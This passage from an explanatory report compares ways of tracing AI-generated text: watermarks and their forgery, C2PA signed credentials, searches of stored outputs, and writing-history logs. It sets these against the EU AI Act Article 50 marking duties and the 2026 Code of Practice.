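An attacker who has learned enough about the key could also forge a provider's mark on text that its model didn't write, either to discredit an honest author or to make the model appear to have written something harmful. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) includes among its criteria how hard a mark is to learn and forge, and how well it survives editing. A longer look-back makes a mark harder to forge but easier to remove.

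The better a watermark survives editing, the more it also survives edits that change the text's meaning. If someone inserts a single "not" into a 400-token answer, the detector loses at most about five scores and will still find the model's watermark, even though the text now means the opposite of what the model wrote. A positive result is therefore evidence of where most of the wording came from, but not that the provider's model made any particular statement.

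The risk of forgery is also an obstacle to a public detector. TextSeal2, the Meta team's proposed watermark, combines two keys, so the provider can publish one and keep the other secret. With the public key alone, a reader could detect 67% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the provider could run the full test in a disputed case. Sander and colleagues note that the secret key exposes tampering with the public signal, but they have not otherwise analysed what attackers could do with the published key.

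## Signed records, stored outputs and the European marking rules

A watermark is part of the wording, so rewriting the text weakens it. Evidence of origin can also be kept outside the wording, in a signed statement attached to a file, a provider's database of past answers or a log of how a document was written. Such evidence doesn't depend on how predictable the prose is, but it is useless once it can no longer be linked to the text.

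### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the open standard for these records. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted the standard, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software that creates the record collects statements called assertions, for example that an AI model generated the file. It bundles them into a claim and signs the claim on behalf of a company, such as the AI provider. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is usually embedded in the file as metadata.

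The company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to the company's name. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. To verify the credential, a reader's software does the following:

1. Check the signature with the public key, and check that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer who has not revoked it.
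2. Check the time-stamp, if there is one.
3. Check that the assertions are the ones the company signed.
4. Compute the hash of the file's content and compare it with the hash in the manifest.

Suppose a provider signs a PDF of a lease with a rent of £840. If someone changes the rent to £910, the hashes no longer match and the signature check fails. A text watermark would survive that edit almost intact.

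Accidental false positives are practically impossible, because a random string would pass as a valid signature less than once in 10³⁸ attempts. But a signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the signer's software wrongly records a chatbot's essay as a person's own work, the signature will still be valid. Anthropic warns that a file may carry Claude's mark because Claude converted or summarised somebody else's work, so even an accurate record can mislead.

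The record is also easy to lose, because saving a file in another format or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. A missing credential is therefore not evidence of who wrote the text.

### Attaching a record to plain text

Copying a paragraph out of a signed PDF normally does not copy the manifest. C2PA has tried to solve this with invisible characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the scheme for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number.

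The scheme uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally select the display form of the preceding character. Unicode has 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so one selector can encode each byte of the manifest. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters, or about 20,000 bytes in UTF-8, compared with about 900 bytes for the visible text of a 150-word email.

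Constable and Hadley accept that the scheme is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. They object that Unicode permits variation selectors only in defined combinations, a rule the scheme ignores. The committee had already discussed a proposal for two control characters to indicate AI involvement, and generally agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in a document's markup.

*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation of a software library, states that the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting. That is an improvement on ordinary metadata, but a program that cleans up unusual characters will delete them, and anyone can remove them using search and replace. Even if they survive, changing one word of the text breaks the match with the hash, and the reader can then tell that the text has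 changed but not how much.

The library also covers two less fragile methods from version 2.4 of the standard. One puts the manifest in a comment block, which suits code, and the other puts it in a web page's HTML. Both lose the manifest when someone copies only the visible words.

C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in an external repository if a file format can't hold them. A reader who has only the text would then need a link to the manifest or a way to search for it by content.

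### Searching a provider's past answers

Krishna and colleagues proposed searching stored outputs by content to defend against their own paraphraser, DIPPER. The provider stores every answer its model gives. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider finds the most similar stored answer and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase usually keeps the subject, the names and the numbers, so it should still resemble its source.

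They tried two search methods. One represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The other, BM25, is a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words. After BM25 finds the best match, the similarity score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

Suppose the stored answer is "The tenant stopped paying rent in March because the boiler had failed", and the suspicious text is "In March the boiler failed, so the tenant stopped paying rent". The sentences have 12 and 11 words and share 10, so the score is 20/23, or 0.87. "The landlord raised the rent in April after fixing the roof" shares only four words with the stored answer and scores 0.35.

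BM25, which matches words, worked better than comparing meanings. With 9,000 stored answers from three models, it found 95.2% of the GPT-2 XL answers that DIPPER had paraphrased at its strongest setting, while comparing meanings found 75.4%. A green-list watermark caught 55.8% of such paraphrases and DetectGPT 7.6%. All these figures are for a false positive rate of 1%. The best results came from shared words, although the proposal is often described as a search for the same meaning, so a paraphraser that also replaced the rare words would probably be harder to catch.

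The search becomes less accurate as the database grows, because a human text is more likely to resemble a stored answer by chance. Krishna and colleagues tested BM25 on up to 15 million stored texts, which is only three days of answers at the five million queries a day they assume for a popular service. The last row of the table gives a rough estimate for about a year of answers, assuming that every 15-fold increase lowers accuracy by as much as the first.

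| Stored texts | Paraphrases found, book-style text | Paraphrases found, Wikipedia-style text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |
| 2 billion (extrapolated) | About 95% | About 63% |

A teacher could limit the search to the weeks when students were working on an assignment, which would reduce the number of candidates. The method also needs less text than a watermark, which usually needs hundreds of tokens. It detected under a quarter of 20-token paraphrases, but its detection rate levelled off at about 50 tokens.

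Sadasivan and colleagues' AUROC bound doesn't rule out this method. Even if human and machine prose were statistically identical, a provider could still recognise an answer it had stored, because the database contains information that the text doesn't.

Searching stored outputs can still produce false positives. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address to one user, the speech enters the database, and the search will flag every later copy. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to catch these cases. Proofreading is a more common problem. If a student asks a chatbot to correct her essay, the corrected essay enters the database and matches her final version almost perfectly. A light correction leaves little trace of a watermark, but a database search can't distinguish the corrected essay from one the chatbot wrote from scratch. The provider could tell them apart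 by also storing her prompt, but this would further reduce her privacy.

### Privacy, deletion and competing providers

Storage is the smallest cost. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's answers would fill about five terabytes a month, based on two billion visits of 500 tokens each. A portable hard disk can hold that much. Usage has grown since, but storing text is still cheap compared with running the models.

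Privacy is a much bigger problem, because even a yes-or-no answer from a detector reveals something about the database. Someone who suspects a coworker has asked a chatbot about an illness could submit likely sentences with the coworker's name and see which match. Krishna and colleagues recommend restricting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting how many queries each can make. These measures reduce the risk but prevent most readers from checking a text.

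European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, which a student could use to remove evidence of cheating. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection is a good enough reason to override such requests. That seems optimistic, because a provider would have to keep millions of innocent people's conversations to identify a much smaller number of cheats, and a court might well find this disproportionate.

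Each provider can search only its own answers, so a teacher would need help from every company whose chatbot a student might have used. No company records what people generate with open models on their own computers.

### Records of the writing process

Authors can also keep a record of how they wrote a text. Google Docs and Microsoft Word can save earlier versions of a document with their dates and times, and a keystroke log records every key press, deletion, pause and paste. The Notre Dame researchers who tested humanized abstracts recommended checking such records.

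In one invented editing history of a 1,200-word essay, a student typed 2,900 words over four days, deleted 1,700 and moved the third paragraph to the beginning. In another, a student typed 1,230 words from start to finish in 35 minutes, with almost no changes. The first history looks like someone working out an argument. The second looks like copying, perhaps from another screen but possibly from the student's own handwritten draft. A sudden paste of 1,200 words is just as ambiguous, because the student may have written them in another program.

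Writing histories can also be faked. A student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly, revising as he goes. A short program can do the typing for him, with random pauses, mistakes and corrections, and an AI agent that controls a word processor could write a weak draft and improve it over several days. A trusted time-stamp, which C2PA supports, would prevent him from backdating a draft but wouldn't show who wrote it. These records are therefore most useful against careless cheating. They also can't reveal that a student read a chatbot's argument and rewrote it in his own words, because that history is genuine.

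A keystroke log has to be running before a student starts writing, so a school that relies on logs must monitor every student to investigate a few. The log shows when students work, how fast they type and what they wrote and then deleted. Students who dictate their essays or use other assistive software may also produce unusual logs without having done anything wrong.

Version histories are less intrusive, since many students' software already keeps them and a student who is accused can decide whether to show them. A fair rule would count a convincing history in the student's favour without treating a missing one as evidence of cheating.

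### Article 50 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has brought some of these methods into general use. Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

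The duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to adapt. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. This extra time probably explains why Anthropic marked its new models before its older ones.

Article 50(1) separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that watermarks and metadata are not enough for this, because users can't perceive them.

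The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out detailed technical measures that providers can follow. Independent experts drafted it with more than 187 participants, and it appeared on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the authorities that its own methods are adequate.

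The authorities can still find that a signatory to a code has broken the law, because the July regulation describes these codes as having limited legal effect and no presumption of conformity.

### The required layers

The Code calls for two layers of marking wherever the format allows, because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. "Containerised" text is in a file format that can carry metadata, such as a PDF, while free-form text is plain text, such as an answer copied from a chat window.

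| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Containerised text | Required | Required |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | Not required | Required |
| Very short free-form text | Not required | Not required |

Copying an essay out of a PDF removes the signature but leaves the watermark. Paraphrasing the essay inside the file weakens the watermark, and the signature no longer matches the text. Someone who does both leaves little evidence of either kind.

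The Code's drafters reasoned that free-form text can't carry metadata. C2PA's invisible characters were meant to carry it, but the Code doesn't require them. According to Constable and Hadley, Microsoft had planned to argue that plain text should fall outside Article 50. The drafters kept plain text in scope and relied on the watermark alone, although they acknowledge that a watermark is less reliable in short texts.

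IPTC (2026), the organisation that sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the Code's rule on signed metadata. It also notes that logging, the approach closest to Krishna and colleagues' database, is optional, so a provider can comply without keeping a searchable archive of the answers it gives users. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft of the Code had suggested logging or fingerprinting for cases such as text, where metadata and watermarks are unreliable.

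Signatories must also preserve existing metadata marks on content that users feed into their systems, as far as technically feasible, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. By 2 February 2027 they need a shared way to direct queries to the right detector, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each provider in turn.

Checking a text against every provider's detector is inconvenient and also increases the risk of a false flag. If 20 detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, a human text checked against all of them has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.01% each, the chance is 0.2%. A signpost that identified the right detector would avoid most of this problem, because the text would not have to go to every detector.

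### Proofread emails and unlabelled articles

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), covers organisations that use AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argues that the two rules lead to absurd results. Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the law doesn't require, while a newspaper can, under this exception, publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers.

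The first half of this criticism is weaker than it sounds for plain text. The exemption lifts the duty to mark edited text but doesn't forbid marking it, and a watermark built into the model can't easily distinguish editing from writing. Light proofreading also leaves almost no detectable watermark, and many emails are too short to test. Anthropic replies that a mark indicates only that Claude may have processed the text.

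The objection is stronger for files. A signature doesn't weaken when the model does less, so if a provider signs every file its system returns, a report in which the model corrected one comma carries the same kind of credential as a report the model wrote. The credential can include an assertion about what the model did, but a reader who sees only an "AI" symbol won't know whether the model wrote the report or corrected a comma.

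The publishing exception has a reasonable purpose, because readers can hold a newspaper responsible for an article whatever tools its staff used. But its value depends on how carefully editors review the text, which readers can't see. An editor who approves 50 machine-written articles in an afternoon may offer little protection against errors.

Readers can't easily check for themselves either. The article may still contain a watermark, but only approved organisations can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's text detectors. The Code allows providers to restrict access to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable, and OpenAI gives a similar reason for restricting its detector. Anthropic says it plans to widen access, and it already offers a free public checker for the credentials on files.

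Online platforms could read the marks automatically and show them to users. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge thinks AI providers will have to work with platforms to make this happen. Pasquarelli also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it, which gives platforms a commercial reason not to display the marks.
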